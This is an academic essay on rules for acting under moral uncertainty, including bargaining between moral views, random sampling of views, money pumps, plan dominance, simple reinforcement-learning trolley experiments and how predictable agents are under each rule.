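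An agent may change its mind before it carries out such a contract. Lloyd holds that old deals don't bind the agent. At each choice, it should work out what the representatives would have agreed to from the beginning if it had always had its present credences and evidence. This prevents a view that the agent has since rejected from benefiting from an old deal, but the agent has to reconstruct its whole history of choices each time.

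Lloyd also has doubts about the Nash formula because it penalises views that are cautious about risk. Suppose a view with 60% credence favours health charities and values a share h of the money at √h. It then treats a certain 36% of the money as equal to a 60% chance of getting it all, since √0.36 = 0.6. If the alternative to a deal is a random draw, this view's representative will settle for less than a risk-neutral one would, and the Nash solution gives health charities only about half of the money. Starting from a proportional division of property avoids this penalty in simple cases where there is nothing to trade.

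For other cases, Lloyd replaces the product with a rule that uses only rankings. The rule applies to deals that leave nobody worse off than disagreement would and that can't be made better for one representative without making another worse off. Each representative first accepts only their favourite deal, and then all of them move down their rankings one deal at a time until they accept a deal in common. If three representatives rank the deals X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z, they settle on Y. This works for views that provide no numbers, but it doesn't account for how much better one deal is than the next.

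#### Small shares for unlikely views

Property rights limit fanaticism. If the agent has one-in-a-million credence in the stranger's view about the wallet, that view's representative owns a millionth of the money. The stranger would get a hundredth of a penny from a wallet containing £100, however high the claimed stakes.

The approach also makes morality less demanding. MacAskill and Ord's argument suggested that 10% credence in Peter Singer's view about poverty is enough to require giving. Plant suggests that someone with that credence should instead give roughly 10% of their spare money, plus whatever the common-sense representative gives.

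However, Kaczmarek and colleagues reach a similar result by reasoning that causes trouble in other cases. They imagine someone who is saving for a car and whose common-sense view is indifferent between buying it and giving the money away. The common-sense representative gains nothing from a deal with Singer's representative, so the person may keep that representative's share, although giving it away would be better on Singer's view and no worse on the other. By the same reasoning, Jane could order the foie gras. An indifferent representative should at least give way when it loses nothing by it, as the repaired versions of the sampling rule and My Favourite Theory require. If the common-sense view favours some spending on oneself, the two views really conflict, and the person can still keep some of the money.

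Lloyd discusses a different problem. Suppose the agent comes to believe that, if one of its views is true, everything that matters on that view is a hundred times as important as it had thought. The division of resources stays the same, because the view's share depends only on the agent's credence in it. Lloyd replies that it makes no sense to compare stakes across views, but this is difficult to accept when the views are closely related. An agent who accepts even a few such comparisons will sometimes find that property rights don't account for an important difference in stakes.

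#### Many small draws

Lloyd observes that the sampling rule's result approaches the proportional split with certainty as the agent draws separately for smaller and smaller sums. Suppose the donor with 60% credence in deworming has £10,000. A single draw gives deworming everything or nothing. With a separate draw for each £100, deworming gets £6,000 on average and usually between £5,000 and £7,000. With a separate draw for each £1, it usually gets within £100 of £6,000.

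If each view values every pound equally, all these procedures have the same average value on every view, and splitting the money only removes the luck. If a cause needs a minimum sum, splitting can be worse. A charity that needs £10,000 to build a well may achieve nothing with £6,000, whereas a single draw has a 60% chance of paying for the well.

### When a choice cannot be divided

Some actions can't be divided between moral views in proportion to the agent's credence in each. For example, an agent can't partly push someone in front of a trolley. Lloyd's solution is to give each view a representative, whose chance of winning a lottery equals the agent's credence in that view. The winner decides what the agent does, but the representatives can make contracts with each other before the draw.

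Often the representatives will agree on a single option, and the draw won't matter. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent is evenly split between a view on which every animal's life is worth 1 and one on which a canary's life is worth only 1/4. Blocking one shaft saves all of one group while the other drowns, and a draw between the two rescues is worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, which is better on both views, so the representatives agree to do that. The same is true of Susan's vial. A draw between her two patients is worth 25 if chimpanzees don't count and 75 if they do, while splitting the vial is worth 49 and 98.

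In George's case the representatives have nothing to trade, and there is a 10% chance that the agent pushes him. Among Kaczmarek and colleagues, one finds this lottery plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Under their alternative, the representatives bargain as if the draw were real, but the agent then takes whichever option has the highest probability of winning, and so leaves George alone.

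This alternative loses much of the appeal of proportional influence when there is no compromise. In the numerical example without D, no deal over A, B and C improves on the draw for all three views, so the agent chooses A, as it would under My Favourite Theory. The alternative also ignores stakes in the same way as that theory.

An agent who faces a series of indivisible choices can still divide the series between views. Over 100 choices like the one in the numerical example, again without D, the agent could choose A 50 times, B 30 times and C 20 times. The average results would be 5.6, 3 and 8, the same as under the sampling rule but without depending on chance.

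When the stakes vary, the representatives can trade choices. Plant considers a diner who would prefer meat but has 40% credence that eating it is seriously wrong and 60% that it is permissible. A meal of part meat and part salad would be a poor compromise, because it is still seriously wrong on the first view. Instead, the diner could order the salad, and in return the other view could get its way on something else, such as doing more charity work. This takes the stakes into account without a shared scale, but only if the agent later makes the promised concession.

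### Learning agents in trolley problems

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes an early attempt to build agents that handle several moral views. The researchers placed simulated agents in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares, where a runaway trolley threatens people on a track. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to numerical rewards. Each moral view had its own reward function, and the researchers set the credence in each view. They compared two voting methods for combining the views to choose each action.

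In Nash voting, every view has the same budget of votes for the whole episode. At each step, a separate learner for each view casts votes for or against each action, and the program multiplies them by the credence in that view. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Casting votes uses up a view's budget. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy, not to the Nash bargaining solution. The learners compete and can't make binding deals.

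Variance voting rules out tactical voting. The program estimates how much total future value each action would produce on each view, normalises these estimates by their variance, weights them by credence and adds them up. The variance is an average over all the situations the agent meets, so one decision can still matter more than another on the same view.

The agents faced the following options, where X is the number of people on the main track.

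| Option | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Switch the trolley towards one person | −1 | −1 |
| Switch the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Trigger a "doomsday" | −300 | −10 |

In the classic version, the agent could do nothing or switch the trolley towards one person. Under Nash voting, the view with more credence always won, however many people were on the main track. Each view had only one decision to influence, so it spent its whole budget even when little was at stake. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in one episode and hid the stakes of the second, the views began to save votes when the first mattered less. Variance voting responded to the number of people in both versions.

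The double version tested compromise by letting the agent do nothing, push the large man, or switch the trolley towards two people. Nash voting almost never chose the switch, because the stronger view could always secure its top-ranked option. It chose the switch occasionally when the learners had trained without knowing which opposing view they would face. Variance voting chose the switch when the credences were fairly close, and more often as X increased.

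Representatives who could make deals would also have found this compromise, because both views prefer switching to a draw between pushing and doing nothing. With six people on the track and equal credences, the draw is worth −3.5 on the utilitarian view and −2 on the deontological one, while switching is worth −2 and −1. Nash voting lacked a way to make and enforce an agreement.

In another version, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could reach the large man. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often told the lie and then didn't push the man. It had estimated the utilitarian value of lying as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, but deontology could outvote it there. The lie then had no utilitarian benefit and was still wrong under deontology. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by basing the estimates on what the combined agent would do next.

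Adding the doomsday option to the classic version made variance voting fail. Neither view ever favoured doomsday, but it often made the agent do nothing when it would otherwise have switched the trolley. A calculation for a single choice with ten people on the track shows why. Without doomsday, the normalised gap between switching and doing nothing is the same size on both views. With doomsday, the gap shrinks to about 0.06 on the utilitarian view and 0.22 on the deontological one, because doomsday's score of −300 stretches the utilitarian scale much more. Nash voting didn't have this problem. Removing options that no view favours would help here, but the problem would return if a third view with a tiny credence preferred doomsday.

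These worlds were very simple, and Ecoffet and Lehman chose the moral values by hand. Training was sometimes unstable, particularly under Nash voting. Still, the experiments show that the voting method can matter as much as the credences assigned to the views. Later work, such as the 2025 planner from Kolker and colleagues, has also tried methods without voting.

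## Consistency over time and exposure to exploitation

The simulated agent lied to the guard and then left the large man alone, so it had lied for a plan it never finished. An agent that keeps resampling its moral view can waste effort in the same way. One reader of Jacobs's post on sortition illustrated this with two envelopes.

### Two envelopes

Somebody has put $10 in one envelope and fake money in the other. The agent has 55% credence that the $10 is in the first envelope and 45% that it is in the second. It can buy either envelope for $1, and then has 100 opportunities to pay another $1 to swap. It learns nothing new, so its credences stay the same.

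If the agent buys the first envelope and keeps it, it makes 0.55 × 10 − 1 = $4.50 on average. If it instead draws one of the two hypotheses before every choice and acts on it, it swaps whenever a draw differs from the one before, which has a probability of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. Over 100 opportunities, it makes about 49.5 swaps and spends about $50.50 on a prize of $10. An agent that draws once and keeps the result spends $1. Even buying the less likely envelope and keeping it would make $3.50 on average.

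The moral version replaces the dollars with small wrongs. Suppose an agent inherits a field and has 55% credence in a view on which the field should become a nature reserve and 45% in a view on which it should become housing. Each change of plan breaks a promise to people who have prepared for the current one. On both views, a broken promise is worth −1 and the wrong final use of the field is worth −10. If the agent redraws which view to follow at each of 100 opportunities to change the plan, it can expect a total of about −54 on the first view and −55 on the second. If it picks either use and sticks to it, the total is never below −10.

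Another reader objected that the envelope doesn't hold a fixed amount for an agent that samples moral views. Each draw changes what the agent counts as valuable, as if the envelope held $10 at one draw, $100 at the next and $1 at the one after. On this account, the agent is inconsistent in practice, but the inconsistency may be worth accepting to avoid fanaticism.

The objection fails because the agent has a standard that lasts from one draw to the next. Drawing a view doesn't change what either view implies about the field. On both views, the whole history, including all the broken promises, is much worse than sticking to one plan. The agent can see this without comparing values across views. It can also limit fanaticism with less loss by drawing only once, since an unlikely view then still has only a small chance of being the one it acts on.

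### An agent that foresees its own draws

The agent in these examples treats every draw as if it were the last. Suppose instead that it knows it will draw again. It has just drawn the view that favours a reserve, the current plan is housing, and 50 opportunities remain. Changing the plan now would break a promise and do almost nothing to secure the reserve, because the final draw will decide what happens to the field. An agent that thinks ahead therefore leaves the plan alone until the last opportunity, and breaks at most one promise instead of about 50. It would have more reason to switch early if the use of the field mattered every day, not only at the end.

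Foresight also gives the agent a reason to bind itself. While acting on the view that favours a reserve, the agent can foresee a 45% chance that the last draw will switch the field to housing. On that view, it is worth giving up almost 5 units to make the reserve irrevocable. On the housing view, the equivalent figure is about 6 units. The reason to bind is stronger on the less credible view because a new draw is less likely to return to it.

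The numerical example shows the same pattern. Leaving the next choice to a new draw is worth 5.6 on T1, 3 on T2 and 8 on T3. If the agent instead binds itself to the best option on its current view, the values are 10, 10 and 40. The agent should therefore be willing to give up 44% of the value of the best option to entrench T1, 70% to entrench T2 and 80% to entrench T3.

The sampling rule protects less well against unlikely views if a view, once drawn, can lead the agent to bind itself to it permanently. Suppose only one of the agent's views, with 1% credence, permits this. Over 100 draws, the agent has a 63% chance of drawing that view at least once, and one draw is enough to make its control permanent. If the agent redraws only after learning something that changes its credences, it also has a reason to stop reading arguments against the view it is acting on, since they could trigger a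 redraw. Some moral views would not support such tactics, for example because they forbid people to manipulate their own future judgement, but the sampling rule itself does not prevent them.

A defender might answer that each stage of the agent does what it should, even though the result is bad. Hedden compares the stages of an agent's life with the players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each act rationally and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, replies that the dilemma arises only because the players have different preferences, whereas an agent with stable preferences has the same ones at every stage. This reply doesn't apply to an agent that redraws, because its stages act on different views, so the comparison fits it well. But the comparison is a weak defence, because the agent created the conflict by choosing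 to redraw, whereas prisoners cannot choose each other's aims.

### Going round in a circle

Some rules cause the same kind of loss even without randomness. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jason, a sales manager with three candidates for one job. Candidate A is a single mother with no other job options. Candidate B is a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background. Candidate C is a young black man from a poor background who has other options. Jason is unsure which of these facts matter morally.

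| Moral view | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | A | B | C |
| Non-consequentialism | 30% | B | C | A |
| Consequentialism | 40% | C | A | B |

If Jason compares the candidates two at a time, C beats A with 70% of his credence, B beats C with 60%, and A beats B with 70%, so his preferences are cyclic. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, which Newberry and Ord call a major theoretical defect of moral parliaments. An agent that follows My Favourite Option has the same problem.

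Suppose Jason has provisionally hired A and follows My Favourite Option. A recruitment agency offers to replace A with C, then C with B, and he accepts both times. It then offers to bring back A for a small fee. The fee is a slight loss on every view, but A is still better than B on views that together have 70% of his credence, so he pays. He now has the candidate he started with and less money. This is a value pump, a series of choices that follow his rule but leave him worse off by his own standards.

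An agent that follows My Favourite Theory takes C and turns down the other offers, because its most credible view has a single order of preference. The expected-value rule also puts the candidates in a single order, once Jason has numbers for them. An agent that samples views is safe if it keeps its first draw. If it draws again for every offer, it has a 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 29% chance of accepting every offer in the cycle and paying the fee.

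#### Whether foresight helps

Jason could avoid this pump by thinking ahead. He knows that if he has B, he will pay to return to A. Trading C for B would therefore leave him with A minus the fee, which he likes less than C. So he accepts the first offer, turns down the second and keeps C.

But the agency can change the order of its offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a version that works as follows:

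1. The agency asks Jason to pay a small fee to keep A and receive no more offers.
2. If he refuses, it offers to replace A with B.
3. If he refuses that too, it offers to replace A with C.

Jason reasons backwards. At the third step he would take C, because C beats A. At the second step he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At the first step he is choosing between A minus the fee and B, so he pays the fee. Thinking ahead leads him to pay to keep A, which he could have kept for nothing.

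Earlier money pumps that worked against agents with foresight required them to trust their own rationality after making an irrational choice. This one requires a much weaker assumption, because every choice that Jason predicts would end the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also extend it into a long series in which each offer costs one cent more than the next. If the agent's preferences are insensitive to one-cent differences, the exploiter can collect more than $1 million at the first step.

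Newberry and Ord think circular preferences are almost unavoidable for a rule that avoids fanaticism. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty is problematically reckless about tiny chances of enormous value, is problematically timid, or ranks options inconsistently across choices. If they are right, circular preferences are a reason to prefer another rule only if that rule's own defects are less serious.

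### A plan that is worse on every view

My Favourite Theory escapes these circles, but it runs into trouble when the agent's credences change. The central example from Gustafsson concerns an agent evenly split between two views, V and W. The agent knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but not for which. Reading the paper will raise its credence in the favoured view by 0.1, to 60%. It will then have to choose between a bold option and a cautious one, with these values:

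| | Bold, on V | Bold, on W | Cautious, on V | Cautious, on W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The argument supports V | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The argument supports W | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Whichever view the argument supports, V or W, becomes the agent's most credible view, and the bold option is best on that view by 5 to 4. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent therefore chooses the bold option in either case.

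To find out what this plan is worth on V, the agent supposes that V is true and asks how likely the argument is to support V. The probability that V is true and the argument supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by the 0.5 probability that V is true gives 0.6. The plan's expected value on V is therefore

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

Being cautious either way is worth 4. The calculation for W is the same, so the cautious plan is better on both views. For a shift of size s, the bold plan is worth 3 + 4s on each view, which is less than 4 whenever s is less than 0.25.

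Before it opens the paper, the agent knows that its rule will on average do worse than another available plan, whichever view is correct. Gustafsson proposes that an acceptable rule should never lead to this. His requirement, plan dominance, is that an agent should not follow a plan if another has a higher expected value on every view in which the agent has some credence. Plan dominance involves no comparison between views, because it compares the plans within one view at a time.

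My Favourite Option, the Borda rule, and expected value with equal ranges or equal variances also fail the test, because with only two options they all follow the view with more credence. Gustafsson argues that the problem is general. Suppose an agent looks only at the choice in front of it and can't compare stakes across views. If it has 60% credence in one view and 40% in another, and they disagree about which of two options to choose, it is hard to see why it would do anything except follow the view with more credence.

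#### Two objections to the example

It may seem artificial that the values depend on which view the argument supports. Gustafsson therefore gives a version in which a coin toss determines them. The cautious option is always worth 6. The bold option is worth 7 on one view and 1 on the other, and the toss decides which view gets the 7. An agent that follows My Favourite Theory is bold only when the toss favours its more credible view. With a shift of 0.1, its plan is worth

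0.6 × (7 + 6)/2 + 0.4 × (6 + 1)/2 = 5.3

on each view. Always being cautious is worth 6, so the problem doesn't depend on the artificial feature.

A more technical objection concerns the figure of 0.6. The truth of a moral view doesn't cause a philosopher to publish an argument for it, so perhaps the agent should keep the probability at 0.5 when it supposes that V is true. This wouldn't rescue My Favourite Theory, since the bold plan would then be worth only 3, and it would rule out choices that look sensible. Suppose that reading the paper raises the agent's credence in the favoured view to 75%. The bold option is worth 5 on that view and 1 on the other, and the alternative is worth 2 and 6. On a shared scale, the bold option has an expected value of 4 and the alternative 3, so the agent should choose the bold option. At a probability of 0.5, though, the bold plan appears to be worth 3 on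 each view and the other plan 4. Gustafsson concludes that it is a mistake to ignore the connection between the argument and the truth.

#### The sampling rule in the same example

Gustafsson's article considers rules that give a definite verdict, but the example extends to sampling with a short additional calculation. Suppose the agent draws a view after reading the paper. If the argument supports V, the agent has a 60% chance of drawing V and being bold, and a 40% chance of drawing W and being cautious. If the argument supports W, it again has a 60% chance of being bold. Its expected value on V is

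0.6 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4) + 0.4 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4) = 3.64.

Suppose the agent draws before reading, when its credences are equal, and keeps the result. If it draws V, it will be bold after an argument for V and cautious after an argument for W. This plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 on V and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 on W. If it draws W, the two values are reversed. Before the draw, the agent therefore expects (4.6 + 2.8)/2 = 3.7 on each view.

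| What the agent does | Expected value on V | Expected value on W |
|---|---|---|
| Follows My Favourite Theory | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Draws a view after reading | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Draws a view before reading and keeps it | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Is always cautious | 4 | 4 |

An agent that keeps its draw never follows a dominated plan. It carries out the plan that is best on the view it draws, so no other plan can be better on both views. An agent that draws after reading the paper has no such guarantee. If it made a separate draw in advance for each possible result, it would have a 36% chance of choosing the dominated plan, which is to be bold after either result.

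Drawing a view at random and keeping it is worth 3.7 on both V and W, while the cautious plan is worth 4 on both. The agent could see this before the draw and would still draw. Keeping the drawn view removes the inconsistency, but part of the loss comes from choosing at random, as it does when the agent passes over option D.

How serious this loss is depends on whether the agent should be judged by its plan or by how it selected the plan. Once the draw has picked a moral view, the agent can defend its plan by pointing out that no plan was better on that view. But it decides to use a lottery before the draw, when that defense isn't yet available. Anyone choosing a rule to live by is in the same position, so the loss on both views is a good reason not to choose sampling.

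### Why adding up value passes the test

With a shared scale, the expected-value rule selects the cautious option whichever view the argument supports, because it scores 4 and the bold option scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. This isn't a lucky feature of the numbers. Suppose one unit on W counts for r units on V. Before reading, the agent's score for a plan is

0.5 × (expected value on V) + 0.5 × r × (expected value on W).

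A plan that is better on both views must have a higher score. A plan's score before reading is the average of the scores its choices will have after reading, weighted by the probability of each result. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring option therefore carries out the plan that had the highest score at the start, and no other plan can be better on both views. The argument requires the agent to update its credences by Bayes' rule and to keep r fixed.

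Normalising separately for each choice breaks the second condition. After an argument for V, the two options are 1 unit apart on V and 3 units apart on W, so giving both views an equal range makes a unit on V count three times as much as a unit on W. The bold option then scores 0.6 × 3 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 9.4 and the cautious one 0.6 × 3 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8, so the agent chooses the bold option. After an argument for W, a unit on W counts three times as much as a unit on V, and the agent chooses the bold option again. This change in the exchange rate between V and W leads it to the dominated plan. The firefighting robot that Szabo and Modgil describe goes wrong for a similar reason within a single choice, because its credences vary with the option it is evaluating.

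However, any fixed exchange rate passes the test, including very strange ones. If r is between 0.5 and 2, the agent is always cautious. Above 2, it is bold after an argument for W and cautious after an argument for V, just as it would be if it were certain of W. Plan dominance can't determine which rate the agent should use.

Gustafsson doubts that anything can fix a non-arbitrary exchange rate between moral views. Suppose there were a universal scale of moral value on which all views could be compared. Two versions of utilitarianism could then rank every option in the same way, although everything matters ten times as much on one as on the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour either version, so an agent would have to divide its credence between them arbitrarily, and the division would affect its choices just as an arbitrary exchange rate would.

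Gustafsson still thinks the expected-value rule may be the best available, because even arbitrary rates give the agent's choices a consistent structure. Gustafsson leaves open the alternative that rational people must be certain of a single moral view, but this doesn't help people who are uncertain. Consistency is also not enough, since an agent with fixed rates will still hand its wallet to a stranger who makes extravagant enough claims.

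### Sticking to a plan

An agent might follow My Favourite Theory and still avoid the losses by adopting a plan at the outset and sticking to it whatever happens, which decision theorists call resolute choice. In the example with the new paper, the agent starts out evenly split between V and W. The best plan according to V is to be bold only after an argument for V, and the best plan according to W is to be bold only after an argument for W. A resolute agent would adopt one of these plans, so it would never be bold in both cases.

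Gustafsson raises two problems. The agent must ignore the new argument when it chooses, but a conscientious person wouldn't ignore moral evidence. The agent must also give special weight to the time when it made the plan, and it is hard to see why an old assessment should override a better-informed one.

*Money-Pump Arguments* separates six accounts of what happens when a resolute agent adopts a plan, and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

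| What happens once the agent has a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| It follows the plan even if it prefers not to | Its preferences already include everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it must change its preferences to avoid exploitation, the original ones were at fault |
| It loses the ability to deviate | People who make plans can still break them, and a way of binding oneself is an extra option that may be costly or unavailable |
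| It gains a higher-order preference for being steadfast | That preference should already count among its overall preferences |
| It cares about having kept to its plan | Having once adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it |
| It follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate | In the pump with the upfront fee, it does prefer to deviate |

These objections are strongest where the plan affects only the agent. Many moral views give weight to commitments, especially when other people rely on them, as in the field example. An agent then has a reason to stay with its plan, but the reason comes from its moral views, not from resoluteness itself.

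An agent that draws a moral view once and keeps it is also making a resolute choice. Suppose it has drawn T3. At its next decision, it still has only 20% credence in T3, and its reasons for drawing the first time apply again, so it needs some reason not to draw once more.

The economist Mark Machina described a case that seems to show that an agent can have a reason to keep the result of a random draw. A mother has a single treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She tosses a coin, Abigail wins, and the mother gives her the treat instead of tossing again. Gustafsson explains this by the value of fairness, since giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from just favouring her. The explanation works because both children had a claim to the treat. Moral views have no such claims, so an agent that has drawn the moral view T3 can't keep it on the grounds of fairness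 to T3. Its only reason to keep T3 is what it would lose by switching, so it has no reason when it would lose nothing.

### Looking beyond the options at hand

The Borda rule and the two forms of normalisation fail in Gustafsson's example because the agent applies them to just two options at a time. It could take more options into account. If it ranks the four possible plans at the start, before reading the paper, the expected values are as follows:

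| Plan | Expected value on V | Expected value on W |
|---|---|---|
| Always bold | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Bold only if the argument supports V | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Bold only if the argument supports W | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Always cautious | 4 | 4 |

Normalising doesn't favour either view, because the values have the same range and variance on both. Always being cautious has the highest total. It also wins under the Borda rule, because it comes second on both views, while each of its closest rivals comes first on one and last on the other.

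Gustafsson objects that the agent's choice then depends on options it can no longer reach. After reading an argument for V, its choice would depend partly on what it would have faced had it read an argument for W instead. This seems strange if the lost options count directly in favour of an act, but less so if they only set the exchange rate, since an agent that follows the expected-value rule must also take its rate from outside its current choice. It is harder to explain why the rate should come from this starting point rather than an earlier or later one.

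The agent could avoid that question by comparing every option anybody might ever face. The Borda scores of most options would then be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and some views have no best or worst possible option. MacAskill and colleagues deal with this by giving every set of options a size, with the set of all options having size 1. Infinitely many worse options can then have a finite total size, such as 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. This also solves the problem of near-copies, because splitting an option in two splits its size.

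The sizes need a justification, and Gustafsson finds none of the candidates convincing. If the sizes reflect which options the agent now expects to face, the original problem returns. If they reflect the agent's initial credences, it is unclear why those should determine its present choices.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to compare only the options at hand, mainly because nobody can estimate where an option ranks among all possible ones. They accept that removing a losing option can then change which option wins, as it does in Jason's hiring case. With all three candidates available, C wins under the Borda rule with a score of 0.2, against 0 for A and −0.2 for B. If A withdraws, B beats C by 60% to 40%.

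### Doubts about money pumps

MacAskill and colleagues are willing to accept such reversals partly because they consider money-pump arguments to be "of dubious cogency". They cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who proposed in 2017 that agents with circular preferences can protect themselves by self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would have rejected if it had chosen directly among all the available results. Jason would never choose A minus the fee if A were also available, so he refuses to pay.

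Gustafsson answers that this conflicts with Jason's preferences. If he refuses, he can predict that he will replace A with B, and he likes B less than A minus the fee. Ahmed responds that a self-regulating agent still avoids exploitation, whether or not its refusal is rational. This helps someone who only wants to keep their money, but it doesn't show that circular preferences are reasonable. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether vulnerability to exploitation proves that an agent is irrational.

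Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because even an agent with faultless preferences may seem bound to lose. Suppose someone offers an agent a little more money at each step of an endless series, but it must return everything and pay a fee if it never stops. Each step looks like an improvement. Gustafsson replies that an agent that thinks ahead can't be required to accept every offer, because if it were, it would foresee the fee and turn down the first one. It may have to forgo some possible gain wherever it stops, but nobody has exploited it.

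These doubts do not affect the example with the new paper, which involves no exploiter, trades or circular preferences. A critic could object that assessing the agent's plans before it reads the paper is odd, because it has no decision to make then. Gustafsson answers by adding an earlier choice between two copies of the whole situation. The plans that are bold throughout are still worse on both views than those that are cautious throughout. The example is therefore stronger evidence against My Favourite Theory than any money pump is against My Favourite Option.

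### Losing to an opponent

In the envelope case, the agent loses money because its choices reverse each other. The person selling swaps doesn't need to guess what the agent will draw, and the agent would lose just as much if the fees were road tolls. Randomness can help in other situations, where an agent loses because somebody anticipates its choices.

Suppose that each night a poacher visits one of two waterholes, and a warden can guard only one. If the warden follows a fixed rule and the poacher knows it, the poacher always goes to the other waterhole and kills an animal, so the warden loses 100 animals over 100 nights. The poacher must have visited one of the waterholes at least 50 times, so a warden who had guarded that one every night would have lost at most 50.

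*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) shows that for any fixed rule, some sequence of losses makes an agent's regret at least half the number of rounds. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) describes the same difficulty in prediction, where an opponent who knows the rule can make every prediction wrong. If the warden tosses a coin each night, the poacher can't succeed more than half the time, even if they know about the coin.

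The coin works because the two waterholes are equally important. Suppose the northern one has rarer animals, so that the warden loses 3 units from a successful raid there and 1 from a raid on the southern one. The warden's best fixed rule is to guard the north every night and lose 1. If the warden guards the north with probability p, the average loss is 3 × (1 − p) from a raid there and p from a raid on the south. These are equal when p is 75%, and the warden then loses an average of 0.75 a night, wherever the poacher goes. If the warden guarded each waterhole half the time, the average loss could be as high as 1.5 a night, which is worse than under the fixed rule.

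The right probabilities therefore depend on what the opponent could take. The sampling rule instead uses the agent's credences in moral views, which would match the right probabilities only by coincidence. A warden evenly split between a view that favours the northern animals and one that favours the southern animals would toss a fair coin, whatever the poacher stood to gain.

Sampling can still do well against an opponent, depending on what the agent samples. *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction* (2019) analyses an agent that predicts a sequence of zeros and ones chosen by an adversary. Its regret grows no faster than the square root of the sequence's length, so its average regret per prediction falls towards zero, even if many of the predictions are wrong. In *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025), the agent starts with a prior over the adversary's strategies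 and samples from it. The paper builds on an earlier result that a form of Thompson sampling is the exact equilibrium strategy in a game where a learner chooses between the advice of three experts. In both papers, the agent is uncertain about what its opponent will do, not about what is valuable.

Protection of this kind also requires frequent draws. If a warden picks a waterhole at random and guards it for a month, the poacher will know which one it is after a few nights. The warden can instead draw a new waterhole every evening while acting on the same moral view throughout. On any view that values the animals at both waterholes, the nightly draw is better than a rule the poacher can anticipate, so the warden has reason to use it without also drawing a moral view at random.

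## How well people can predict each kind of agent

Most people who deal with an agent, such as colleagues, customers and neighbours, need to know what it will do so that they can plan. Opponents are the exception, and unpredictability can protect an agent from them, as it protects a warden from a poacher. People may want to forecast the agent's next act, the mix of its acts over many choices, or the worst thing it might do. The same rule can make one of these easy to forecast and another hard.

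Suppose an observer knows everything in the numerical example, including the agent's credences and its rule, but not the result of any draw. The observer can predict with certainty that the agent will choose A under My Favourite Theory, C under the expected-value rule and D under maximin. If the agent samples, the best guess is A, which is right half the time. Information theorists measure this kind of uncertainty in bits, with one bit for the toss of a fair coin. Here it comes to

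0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 1.49 bits.

That is close to the 1.58 bits for three equally likely options. The observer has less than a one in a thousand chance of correctly guessing ten acts in a row.

The mix of acts is much easier to forecast. An agent that redraws for every choice will usually choose A between 40 and 60 times in 100 choices, and between 4,900 and 5,100 times in 10,000. A supplier who serves thousands of such agents can therefore stock the right amounts, but someone who lives next to one of them can't plan around what it will do tomorrow.

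If the agent draws one moral view and keeps it, it will choose the same option all 100 times, but at first the observer can't tell which option that will be. Once the agent discloses the view it drew, its later acts are as predictable as those of an agent that is certain of one view. Even without disclosure, the observer can infer the view from seeing one choice in this example, because A, B and C are each best on a different view.

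For people whom an agent could harm, the worst act it might choose matters most. Suppose the agent also has 0.1% credence in a fourth view, which recommends an option E that is worth −100 on the other three. An agent that samples has a 0.1% chance of choosing E each time, so if 10,000 copies of it make one choice each, about ten will choose E. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent won't choose E unless the fourth view becomes its favourite. D is worth more than −100 on the first three views, so under maximin the agent won't choose E if D is also worth more than −100 on the fourth. Under the expected-value rule, the agent chooses E only if E is worth more than about 108,000 on the fourth view (taking C as worth 0 on that view), so an observer can't rule out E without ruling out a value that high.

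### What the observer has to know

Few observers know an agent's credences and values exactly. Under the expected-value rule, the forecast depends on how much C is worth on T3. D's expected choiceworthiness is 6.6 and C's is 0.2 times its T3 value, so the agent switches from C to D if that value falls below 33. If the observer thinks any value from 20 to 60 is equally likely, a forecast of C has a 67.5% chance of being right. To do better, the observer needs to know the agent's exchange rates between views, which even the agent may find hard to justify.

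After seeing the agent choose C once, the observer can predict that it will choose C again whenever it faces the same options with the same credences. If an agent makes a fresh draw each time, watching it won't raise the observer's chance of guessing the next draw above 50%.

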